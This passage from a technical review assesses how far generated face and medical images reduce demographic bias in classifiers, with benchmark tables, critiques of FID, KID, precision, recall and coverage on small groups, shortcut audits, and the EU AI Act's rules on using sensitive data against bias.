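For face recognition, Karpukhin and colleagues made a separate set of 500,000 pictures, 50 for each of 10,000 invented people, and compared it with two earlier generated sets. The second column of the table is an average over five standard benchmarks of real photographs. The third compares the racial group with the most misses with all groups combined, at a cutoff that lets through 0.1% of non-matching pairs. The last is the accuracy gap on Balanced Faces in the Wild, a test set balanced by race and sex.

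| Training set | Average accuracy | Worst group's miss ratio | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Face | 93.5% | 1.53 | 8.7 points |
| HyperFace | 88.4% | 1.28 | 6.8 points |
| SynthFaces | 76.4% | 1.10 | 4.3 points |

SynthFaces has the smallest gaps and by far the lowest accuracy. The paper includes no real training set for comparison, but on the same five benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%, systems trained on CASIA-WebFace average about 94.5% in the study by Chang and colleagues and 94.8% in the one by Korshunov and colleagues.

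The miss ratio makes SynthFaces look better than it is. It is

ratio(g) = miss rate of group *g* / miss rate of everyone

so it shrinks when everyone's miss rate is high. A group that misses 2% when the average is 1% has a ratio of 2, while one that misses 55% when the average is 50% has a ratio of 1.1. The paper doesn't give the miss rates themselves, but the accuracy figures set a minimum. The benchmarks have equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so

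accuracy = 1 − (false match rate + miss rate) / 2.

If the best cutoff gives 76.4% accuracy, then at a false match rate of 0.1% the system must miss at least 47% of matching pairs on average. A group in which it missed every matching pair would therefore have a ratio of only about 2.1. Vec2Face reached 2.2 on a benchmark where it was 99.3% accurate, because it made so few errors that a handful in one group could double the rate.

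Karpukhin and colleagues also describe the drop from 1.53 to 1.10 as a 40% reduction, but it is 28%. They give two reasons for the low accuracy. In the main text, they suggest that balanced training data can lower accuracy on these benchmarks, and in the appendix, they say the model was at an earlier stage of training. If the second reason is right, a fully trained version could have higher accuracy and different gaps.

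They also used SynthFaces to train a vision-language model to identify a person's sex, race and age. Average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.7%, but the test pictures came from the same pipeline, so this is weak evidence of accuracy on real photographs.

### Balanced generated faces against real ones

Korshunov and colleagues compared training on balanced generated faces with training on real photographs, using about 10,000 people in every training set and the same network for each. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate 200 people in each of 56 combinations of age, race and sex, then made more pictures of each person with Arc2Face and similar tools. The table gives percent accuracy on RFW and the standard deviation across its four groups.

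| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 87.4 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 2.56 |
| WebFace42M sample (real) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 3.03 |
| DCFace (generated, unbalanced) | 73.3 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 4.67 |
| Balanced, Arc2Face only | 78.2 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 1.45 |
| Balanced, mixed tools | 74.6 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 1.06 |

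The last row has the smallest spread between groups, but the system trained on CASIA-WebFace would serve a Black user much better because it is 12.8 points more accurate for the African group. Both balanced sets narrow the gap mainly by lowering accuracy for every group, most of all for Caucasian faces.

Balance did help compared with other generated faces. The Arc2Face version beat DCFace by 4.8 points on African faces. It did 4.3 points worse on Indian faces, perhaps because the prompts had categories for White, Black, East Asian and Hispanic people but none for South Asian people.

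Yeung and colleagues got a better result with VariFace, which balances generated people by race and sex and separately controls how much each person's pictures vary. Its generator was trained only on CASIA-WebFace. On five standard benchmarks, a recognition model trained on VariFace images came within 0.65 points of one trained on the same number of real photographs. With more generated images, it beat the model trained on real photographs by 1.0 point on those benchmarks and 3.8 points on RFW. This fits the idea that a generator can recombine what it has learned into more useful training data, although VariFace also relied on CLIP and an existing recognition model, which added outside information.

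### The FRCSyn competitions

FRCSyn is a public competition for recognition systems trained on generated faces. DeAndres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues (2024), in *Second FRCSyn-onGoing*, report on its second round, which let teams use any generator. Each team trained the same network twice, once on CASIA-WebFace alone and once with generated faces. The bias task tested both versions on eight groups and ranked teams by

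score = average accuracy − standard deviation across groups.

The company ID R&D won both tracks that allowed only generated faces. ADMIS, a team from Fudan University and Tencent, won the track that combined generated faces with CASIA-WebFace. The table gives each winner's accuracy in percent.

| Group | ID R&D, real only | ID R&D, generated only | ADMIS, real only | ADMIS, real and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
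| Asian women | 85.7 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 96.2 |
| Asian men | 90.0 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 97.3 |
| Black women | 94.1 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Black men | 95.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| Indian women | 87.1 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Indian men | 90.8 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| White women | 97.6 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| White men | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Standard deviation | 4.40 | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.75 |

Here the gap narrowed because the worst-served groups improved, which is what a developer would want. But ID R&D's result doesn't show that generated faces beat real ones, because the team trained its generators on WebFace42M's tens of millions of photographs, while the rules limited the comparison system to CASIA-WebFace's half a million. The team also took its 50,000 identities from the weights of a recognition network. Such a network usually has one set of weights for each person in its training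 data, so the identities may belong to real people.

The comparison systems' accuracy also varied a lot. ID R&D's averaged 92.4% and ADMIS's 96.0%, although both were trained on the same photographs. A third team reported a 24% advantage over real data, which implies that its comparison system was only about 73% accurate.

ADMIS is the better guide because it trained its main generator on CASIA-WebFace. A second generator, which supplied the identities, was trained on the Flickr portraits. When ADMIS trained its recognition system on 500,000 generated faces and no real ones, accuracy was 1.5% below that of its real-data system. Using about three times as many invented people raised accuracy to 0.6% above the real-data system, a lead about as large as the difference between ADMIS's real-data systems in the two tracks.

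DeAndres-Tame and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps mainly to controlling the balance of groups. The entries only partly support this. ID R&D spread part of its sample evenly over clusters of similar faces. ADMIS had no step for balancing race or sex, yet its standard deviation with 500,000 generated faces was 0.80, lower than the 1.07 for SRCN_AIVL, which balanced its faces by ethnicity. As with the chest X-rays, more varied training images may explain much of the improvement.

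Most teams used DCFace, even though its pictures are fairly low in resolution and detail. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for variety rather than realism.

A newer competition gave every team the same generated faces and asked them to adapt CLIP. In *IJCB-AFMFR 2026*, Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues (2026) report that the winner of the larger track reached 90.8% on RFW's African group and 95.1% on its Caucasian group. Every entry did best on Caucasian faces, which the organisers attribute to CLIP's original training.

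The results also show that error ratios can make weak systems look better than they are. The entry with the lowest ratio of worst-group to best-group error (1.60, compared with 2.08 for the winner) was only 74.0% accurate on African faces.

### From benchmarks to real footage

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, warn that deepfake detectors can learn to rely on traces of a particular generator, and that fairness gains from generated faces may not carry over to real footage. They base this on two earlier studies and did not test it themselves.

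The risk is probably greater for deepfake detection than for recognition. A detector has to tell generated faces from real ones, so adding generated faces as extra "real" examples of a scarce group would train it to label them as real. The traces left by generation don't help a recognition system tell people apart if every invented person has them. The gains described above were also measured on real photographs, so some of the benefit carries over to real faces.

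Most of those photographs are web pictures, however, and results can change on harder material. Korshunov and colleagues also tested on IJB-C, which mixes photographs with video frames. Their balanced set with 24 pictures per person had the best combined score for accuracy and evenness of any generated set on RFW. On IJB-C, at a false match rate of 0.01%, the system trained on that set recognised only 27.0% of matching pairs, while one trained on 16 pictures per person recognised 68.9%. A developer who tested only on RFW would therefore have picked the version that did much worse on IJB-C. The problem isn't limited to generated faces, since a system trained on the real photographs in CASIA-WebFace recognised only 15.9%.

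Brown and Russell's own method does not require new faces. They leave the detector unchanged and train a small network to correct its score using an embedding of the face, without group labels. On OpenForensics, a collection of real and manipulated faces, this gave the highest overall accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods they compared, for both detectors they tried.

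## Tests that generated images should pass before use

A developer can check generated images one at a time, compare the whole set with real images, and train a classifier on them and test it on images of real people. Checking single images takes the least effort, so it makes sense to start there. Each check needs a separate result for each group, because an average over the whole set can look fine even when every image of a small group is wrong.

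### The requested group and label

A generated image is labeled with the group and diagnosis in its prompt, so the label is wrong if the image shows something else. Developers usually check for this by running an existing classifier on the images and counting how often its output matches the prompt, as in the screening step for RoentGen-v2.

That count mixes the generator's mistakes with the classifier's. Suppose the classifier recognises a share *s* of the real members of a group and wrongly assigns a share *f* of everyone else to it. If it assigns a share *q* of the generated images to the group, then

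true share = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a classifier accepts 70% of correct images (s = 0.70) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), and accepts 57% of all the generated images (q = 0.57). The true share of correct images is then 80%. A developer who took 57% as the true share would think the generator much worse than it is. Using the classifier as a filter would also discard 30% of the correct images.

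For a small group, *s* is uncertain too. If the developer has only ten real images of the group and the classifier recognises seven, the 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from 40% to 89%, and the true share could be from 62% to 100%. Paying people to label 100 of the generated images would give the share to within about eight percentage points, if people agree on the attribute.

### Asking specialists

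Specialists can judge both whether an image looks real and whether it shows the right condition. *Synthetic Generation and Latent Projection Denoising of Rim Lesions in Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) describes separate tests of the two. A radiologist reviewed 110 real and generated brain-scan slices that had not been picked for quality. In one experiment the radiologist judged whether each slice was real or generated, and in another whether the lesion had a rim, the feature the generator was meant to produce.

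Someone guessing at random on 110 slices would get between 41% and 59% right 95% of the time, so a score in that range means the radiologist can't reliably tell real slices from generated ones. With 20 slices the range widens to between 28% and 72%, so a generator with obvious faults could pass.

In the blinded review of FairGen by Li and colleagues, experts picked the generated image over the real one as the better example of the disease in 85% of the skin comparisons but only 25% of the brain MRI ones. A figure far above 50% doesn't prove that the generated images are realistic, because they may show the disease more clearly than most patients do, like the textbook cases that Ktena and colleagues described.

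Specialists who rarely treat patients from a group may not know what to look for. The test should therefore include real images of the same group. If the specialists misdiagnose those, their approval of the generated images is weak evidence that those images are accurate.

### FID and how it hides a failure

A generator can pass both checks and still produce a set that differs from real images, for example by making everyone look middle-aged. FID measures this kind of difference. Write μ_r for the average embedding of the real images and *A* for their covariance, a table that records how much each number in the embedding varies and which ones vary together. Write μ_g and *B* for the generated images. Then

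FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½)

where Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. If the embedding is a single number with standard deviation σ, this reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

Suppose FID is computed from a single number per image, and that number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images of every group. The generator matches this in 95% of its images. The other 5% all show one group, and their mean is 1 instead of 0, with the same standard deviation. The whole generated set then has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.023, which gives an FID of about 0.003. The FID for that group alone is 1, more than 300 times higher. If the group made up only 1% of the generated images, the whole-set FID would fall to about 0.0001, although the group's images would be just as wrong.

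Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating FID for each group and reporting its variance between groups. For skin images, the variance fell from 862 with plain Stable Diffusion to 317 with FairGen. The variance should be read alongside the FID scores, since a generator that drew every group equally badly would have a variance of zero.

FID also doesn't show the direction of an error. A generator that draws dark skin too light can get the same score as one that draws it too dark. According to *What FID Hides* (2026), several proposed replacements share this weakness.

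### Why FID fails with few images

FID is also unreliable when calculated by group, because some groups have few images. The standard embedding represents each image as 2,048 numbers. A hundred images can vary in at most 99 directions, so the group appears to have no variety in the other 1,949, and even a perfect generator would get a bad score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, calculate the size of this error for normally distributed embeddings. With *d* numbers per embedding and *n* images, the usual estimate is too high by an amount that can grow like d²/n. The number of images needed to keep the error small therefore grows like d². For the standard embedding, d² is about 4.2 million before constant factors, while researchers typically use 50,000 images.

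The proof assumes that the developer knows the real distribution exactly but has few generated images. For a small group, real images are scarce, while a generator can make any number of images. The formula treats the two sets alike, so the same problem arises when the real images are the scarce ones.

An earlier correction, FID∞, relies on most of the error being proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of images. The developer calculates FID on a third of the images and again on the other two thirds, then doubles the second result and subtracts the first. Suppose the true FID is 10 and the error is 30,000/n. The calculation gives 40 with 1,000 images and 25 with 2,000. Doubling 25 and subtracting 40 gives the true FID of 10.

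Chen and colleagues extend this idea and introduce a method that needs as few images as any method can, apart from constant factors. On ImageNet generators, one of their corrections was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. But they also prove that no method can get the error below about √(d/n). That limit is 22 times higher with 100 images than with 50,000, so better formulas won't make FID reliable for a group that small.

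Comparing groups of different sizes is also unfair, because the smaller group tends to get a worse score even if the generator reproduces both equally well. A developer should use the same number of images from each group. It also helps to split each group's real images in half and compare the halves, which shows what score a perfect generator would get with that few images.

### Comparing pairs of images

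The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), introduced in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), avoids the built-in error. It is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pairs of images. If k(x, y) measures how similar two embeddings are,

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated).

The first two averages leave out each image's comparison with itself. The result is right on average for any number of images, though a single result from only a few images can be far off.

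*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) adds a significance test to this measure. The test shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" 500 times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the actual ones. On brain MRI, two sets of real scans from different patients passed, and every generated set failed.

The test would miss most differences with only a few dozen images, so a pass is weak evidence that a small group's images are right. With thousands of images, it can detect differences too small to matter.

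The choice of real images also affects the test result. Nishankar and colleagues took one slice from each of 500 patients. When they instead took the files in order, the two sets of real images came from different hospitals, and the test found a difference between them. If all the real images of a small group come from one hospital, a developer could easily mistake the effects of that hospital's scanner for a feature of the group.

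The result also depends on the embedding. Nishankar and colleagues scored single images by their distance from the average real scan and measured how well this score separated real scans from generated ones. Embeddings from a network trained on medical scans gave an AUC of 0.82, while the standard FID embedding gave 0.56 and CLIP gave 0.58, both close to guessing. Medical training doesn't always produce a better embedding, though. They cite a study in which networks trained on everyday photographs matched experts' rankings of medical image generators more closely than networks trained on medical scans did.

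### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A single score can't distinguish unrealistic images from images that all look alike, so precision and recall measure the two problems separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. To mark out the region for each set, the developer draws a ball around every image in it, just large enough to reach that image's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set.

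An unusual real image has distant neighbours and so gets a large ball, which bad generated images can fall into. Members of a small group are often unusual compared with the rest of the dataset, so precision may be least strict where the generator is weakest. Density reduces this problem by counting how many real balls each generated image falls into. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that unusual images still affect density.

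Another fault of recall is that it can rise when generated images are removed. When Nishankar and colleagues removed 80% of them, recall rose from 0.09 to 0.31 because the remaining images were further apart, which made their balls larger. Coverage avoids this by drawing balls only around the real images and counting how many contain at least one generated image. (This is different from the coverage that τ sets a minimum for, which is a count of images.) In the same test, coverage fell from 0.38 to 0.15. The researchers removed images at random, so the test shows how the measures respond to fewer images, but not whether they would detect a missing type of patient.

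Even a perfect generator won't score 100%. With k = 5 and equally many real and generated images, a ball is empty only if the five nearest images are all real, which happens by chance 1 time in 32. The expected score is therefore 96.9%, and the second set of real scans scored 97.0%.

Coverage is unreliable for very small groups. In a group of six real images with k = 5, the ball around each image extends to the image farthest from it, so one average-looking generated face could fall inside all six balls and bring coverage to 100%.

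*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives examples of precision and recall misranking generators on ImageNet. A one-step generator scored higher on recall than a 250-step one (0.38 against 0.35) but did worse on every other measure. The paper proposes Chamfer distance, which measures how far images in one set are from their nearest neighbours in the other. Measuring from the generated images tests realism, and measuring from the real ones tests coverage. Chamfer distance doesn't need the balls used to calculate precision and recall, but a generator that copied its training images would get an excellent score for realism.

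### Variety

Coverage gives some idea of variety, but other measures, such as the Vendi Score, need no real images. The Vendi Score estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. If a set has ten identical pictures of each of five people, and pictures of different people have nothing in common, the score is 5. A developer can calculate it for a group of any size. However, strange errors in images also count as variety, so the score is only meaningful for images that passed the earlier checks.

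Variety also means including difficult cases. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested how hard generated images were for classifiers to recognise, on the reasoning that images that added something new should cause some errors. It concluded that the generated images tended to be simplified, typical examples. A wrong label can also cause an error, so someone needs to check the misclassified images before treating them as useful difficult cases.

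### Copies of training images

A generator trained on 40 pictures of a group may reproduce them. This adds nothing new to the dataset, compromises the privacy of the people in the pictures, and can put near-copies of the test images into the training data.

Copying real images improves a generated set's scores on the other measures. When Nishankar and colleagues replaced half of a generated set with slightly altered real scans, MMD² improved from 0.073 to 0.017 and coverage rose from 38% to 98%. Any set with surprisingly good scores therefore needs a check for copies.

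One proposed check counts the generated images that are closer to a real image than the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. When its developers added copies of real images, the count rose almost exactly in line with the share of copies. But about 50% of images from new real patients would also be counted, because half of all real images fall below the median distance. The check therefore can't distinguish a perfect generator from a poor one whose output is half copies.

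To test whether a generator copies its training images, a developer can set aside some of the group's real images before training. The developer then compares each generated image with the training images and an equal number of the images set aside, and records which set contains the closest match. If the generator doesn't copy, the closest match should be a training image about half the time. Setting images aside leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when the group has few images to begin with.

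The result also depends on which images the developer searches. Nishankar and colleagues compared the generated scans with 500 slices, but the generator had trained on 38,781. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) reports no duplicates between 1,727 generated faces and 558 real test images, but notes that this doesn't show the faces are independent of the generator's training data. The developer should also calculate the copy rate for each group. If 400 of 10,000 generated images show a small group, and all 400 are copies but none of the others are, the overall rate is only 4%.

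### The shortcut from generating only the small group

Adding generated images only where real ones are missing can create the kind of shortcut described earlier for CelebA. Suppose a skin dataset has 200 real photographs of dark skin, 10 malignant and 190 benign, and the developer generates 180 malignant ones to balance the two classes. A classifier could then label every generated image malignant and every real one benign. It would be right on 370 of the 380 images, or 97%, but miss all ten real cancers.

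The developer can reduce this risk by also generating benign images. The last column of the table shows, in bits, how much someone would learn about the diagnosis from knowing only whether an image was real or generated. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Generated images added | Malignant among real | Malignant among generated | Information from the source |
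|---|---|---|---|
| 180 malignant | 5% | 100% | 0.85 bits |
| 180 malignant, 180 benign | 5% | 50% | 0.18 bits |
| 180 malignant, 3,420 benign | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |

The last option removes the shortcut and still adds 180 cancers on dark skin, but cancers remain as rare as before. Qraitem and colleagues keep the two kinds of image apart because of this trade-off.

### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

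G-AUDIT, a tool that news outlets covered in July 2026, looks for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, describe how it works. For each recorded attribute, such as age or camera settings, it calculates two numbers. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

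utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, and H(Y | A) is what remains once the attribute *A* is known. The last column of the table above is the same quantity, without the paper's adjustment for chance. Detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. An attribute is a risk if both are high, because the classifier can then see it and gain from using it.

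They tried it on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images sorted into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the file, and probably reveal which camera or clinic a picture came from. To estimate the damage they could do, the team added an artificial mark that was as informative about the diagnosis as these attributes, trained a classifier, and then reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images. AUC fell by about 0.2. Skin colour scored zero, which means only that it didn't predict malignancy in this dataset. A classifier could still do badly on dark skin because it had seen so little of it.

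Senior researcher Mathias Unberath told ICT&health (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*) that developers have "little control over which features a model ultimately uses". This is a good reason to check the data first, but the tool the article describes can only test attributes that someone recorded.

None of the paper's examples included generated images, but a developer could add "real or generated" as another attribute and use the same calculation. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a test that covers only whether generated images can be detected. A network was trained to separate 2,500 real images from 2,500 generated ones, using only healthy patients so that it couldn't rely on signs of disease. It did little better than chance.

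About 500 of those images, a tenth of the total, were used for testing, so a network with random outputs would usually have an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. With ten real and ten generated images, the range would be roughly 0.24 to 0.76, which is too wide to rule out traces. A stronger network might also detect traces that this one missed.

The developer could also test the finished classifier for the shortcut by running real benign photographs partway through the generator, as Geng and colleagues did with retrieved ones, and then classifying the results. If the classifier labels many more of them malignant than before, it has learned the generator's traces.

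Synthetic pretraining, in which the network trains on generated images before real ones, is the best-supported way to avoid the shortcut. In tests by Qraitem and colleagues on pictures of animals, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% when the network trained on generated images first and 59.6% when it trained on them last. The generated set also has to be balanced. On celebrity faces, pretraining on a balanced set gave 82.3%, compared with 69.6% for a set as skewed as the real data.

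A developer who prefers to mix real and generated images can treat the two kinds within each group as separate groups and reweight them. Such a correction raised one mixing method's worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to 69.0%, averaged over the datasets tested, close to the 70.3% from pretraining alone. But it doubles the number of groups, which makes small ones harder to handle.

### Does the classifier improve?

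Generated images that pass the earlier tests may still not improve a classifier. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) found that selecting generated scans by how typical their embeddings were did not reliably help a simple classifier. The final test is therefore to train one classifier with the generated images and one without, and compare them on real images of the under-represented group.

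The classifier trained without generated images should get the same tuning as the one trained with them, along with reweighting or repeated images, since these take almost no extra effort. The test images must come from people whose pictures trained neither the classifier nor the generator. The developer should decide how many generated images to add by looking at results for each group. In the facial phenotyping study, the setting with the highest overall accuracy did not have the highest average across classes.

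The main weakness of these tests is usually that they use too few images. If a classifier gets 8 of 10 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 49% to 94%. If it gets 24 of 30 right, the interval is 63% to 90%.

Testing the classifiers trained with and without generated images on the same test images gives a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they disagree affect the result. If adding generated images corrects a wrong answer on 20% of the test images and makes a right answer wrong on 10%, accuracy rises by ten percentage points.

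| Real test images of the group | Corrected | Spoiled | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −23 to +43 points |
| 30 | 6 | 3 | −9 to +29 points |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | −1 to +21 points |
| 300 | 60 | 30 | +4 to +16 points |

With 10 or 30 images, the same result could easily come from a classifier that had become worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size, a developer needs about 230 images, or about 940 for a five-point gain with the same amount of disagreement between the old and new classifiers. Thirty images can reveal a very large gain, but only if the new classifier gets almost nothing wrong that the old one got right. These figures assume one image per person, and if the aim is to catch more cancers, they are numbers of cancers.

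Published studies often test on far fewer photographs. In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), the accuracies in one test are consistent with groups of 15, 17 and 11 photographs. For the smallest group, accuracy was 81.8% after training on generated images alone and 90.9% after adding real images to the training data, which in a group of 11 is a difference of one photograph.

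### What medical studies have checked

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Of these, 101 measured image quality automatically, and only 50 had human readers judge the images.

Adding generated images to real ones usually improved classifiers a little, with median gains of 4.3% for accuracy, 4.0% for AUC, 5.3% for recall and 7.8% for precision. For segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, the median gain in overlap with the correct outline was 1.2%. Training only on generated images lowered that overlap by 10.2%.

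The review judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias. Studies that find no benefit are also less likely to be published, so the true medians may be smaller. The gains come from many diseases and types of scan, and they don't show what happened to small groups. They do give a sense of scale, and confirming a gain of that size, four or five percentage points, would take over 900 test images of a group.

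### Provenance labels and repeated training

If a developer publishes a dataset enlarged with generated images, someone else may train the next generator on it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that training successive models on earlier models' output can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even if the original data were unbiased.

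A simple calculation shows why small groups are more vulnerable. Suppose a generator learns the average and the variance of one feature from *n* images of a group, then makes *n* new images for the next generator to learn from. Each round loses a little variety, and after *t* rounds the expected variance is

original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t.

After ten rounds, a group with 2,000 images keeps 99.5% of its variance, but a group with 20 images keeps only 60%. If the 20 real images stay in the training data in every round, alongside 20 generated ones, the variance settles at about 98%. Real generators are far more complicated, but the example suggests that developers should keep the original images and add generated ones to them.

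A generator can also shrink a group's share of the dataset by producing slightly too few images of it. If each round produces 10% fewer images of the group than it should, the group's share falls to about 35% of the original after ten rounds.

Each image needs a provenance label so that later users can tell real images from generated ones. At a minimum, the label should record whether the image is generated, which generator and version made it, the prompt, and any real photograph it started from. Recording the source photograph also lets users check whether a generated image was made from a photograph in the test set. Training on such an image leaks test data to the classifier and can inflate its test accuracy.

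The label marking an image as generated belongs in a separate table that stays with the dataset, because information stored inside an image file is easily lost when someone resizes or converts the file. A watermark in the picture is harder to lose, but if only the generated images have one, a classifier can use it as the kind of shortcut that the earlier tests are meant to detect.

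## European law, consent and the charge of diversity-washing

In the European Union, some developers will be legally required to close coverage gaps. Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers the data used to develop high-risk systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces, and AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

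*Article 10*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. Developers must also look for and counter biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and work out how to close gaps in the data.

The article sets no coverage threshold. What counts as representative depends on where the system will be used and on whom, so a skin classifier could be acceptable in one country and not in another. A combination of datasets can also meet the requirement.

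Article 10 requires developers to address where their data came from and what they assume it represents. A developer who adds generated images of dark skin is assuming that the images represent patients with dark skin, and would have to justify that assumption. Article 10 does not settle whether generated images make a dataset more representative.

### Six conditions for using sensitive data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include health and racial or ethnic origin but not age or sex. A developer can therefore count the older women in a face dataset under the ordinary rules, but needs a specific legal ground to record who is Black. Medical images are even harder to handle, because a patient's photograph with a diagnosis is itself health data.

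Explicit consent is one such ground, and the AI Act adds another for work against bias. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, discusses the original version, Article 10(5), and the clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law behind it. The current version is Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added. It allows the use of sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only under six conditions:

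1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
2. The developer limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the developer controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or can access it.
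5. The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. The developer's records explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

Some of the methods described earlier would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. Chameleon sends real photographs from the dataset to OpenAI as guides, which looks like giving another party access. Mousavi and colleagues' method shows photographs to workers on Mechanical Turk. A developer relying on Article 4a would probably have to run the generator in-house and have its own staff label the pictures.

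Deleting the original labelled photographs causes a different problem, because the bias could return if a developer retrains the classifier a year later, and no labelled photographs would be left to detect it. Developers also couldn't keep the originals in the training data for each new generator. These readings of the text are not settled law.

### When are generated images good enough?

The first condition favours generated images over sensitive real ones, but Article 4a doesn't define "effectively". In Chameleon's animal experiment, generated images gave about two thirds of the improvement that real ones did. For a cancer classifier, losing the other third could mean missed cancers, so the developer would have a good case for using real images. The case would be much weaker for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

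The case for real data is stronger for detecting bias than for correcting it. In the chest X-ray audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, the underdiagnosis rate measured on generated patients was off by about ten percentage points at best, which could hide a real bias or show one that doesn't exist.

The condition is also circular, because a generator has to learn what a group looks like from pictures of that group. Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a generator on 60 photographs of eczema on dark skin. The photographs are health data, and labelling them by skin tone may also reveal ethnic origin. Under the first condition, generated images take priority over real ones, but if the hospital relies on Article 4a, it has to meet all six conditions before it can use the real photographs to make the generated ones.

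The hospital could instead use a generator that someone else has trained. This would avoid training on its own patients' pictures, but the generator was still trained on other people's, and the results may be poor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on images that unmodified Stable Diffusion made from text, and the classifier did little better than guessing on dark skin.

A failure like that would at least help a developer meet the sixth condition, because it is evidence that other data doesn't work. But demonstrating the failure requires real test photographs of dark skin, which are sensitive too. The most workable reading is probably that a developer may keep a small, well-protected set of real images for testing, but must justify any wider use separately.

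The hospital can avoid this circularity if patients explicitly agree to the use of their photographs. It can then rely on the GDPR's consent rule instead of Article 4a, and the question of whether generated images would have been enough seems not to arise.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 10(5) let only the providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It would have extended this permission to organisations that build or use any AI system or model. It would also have lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest.

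The EU's data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but objected to the lower standard. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they asked for a strict necessity standard in all cases, for use of such data to be limited to sufficiently serious risks, and for examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify using it.

They got most of this. The final text applies the "strictly necessary" standard to every system. Outside the high-risk duties, it covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Its preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The text makes clear that the extension creates no new duty to look for bias.

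The European Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed them on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). They took effect on 27 July.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, for listed uses such as remote face identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
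| Permission to use sensitive data against bias | Same as Article 10 | Already in force |

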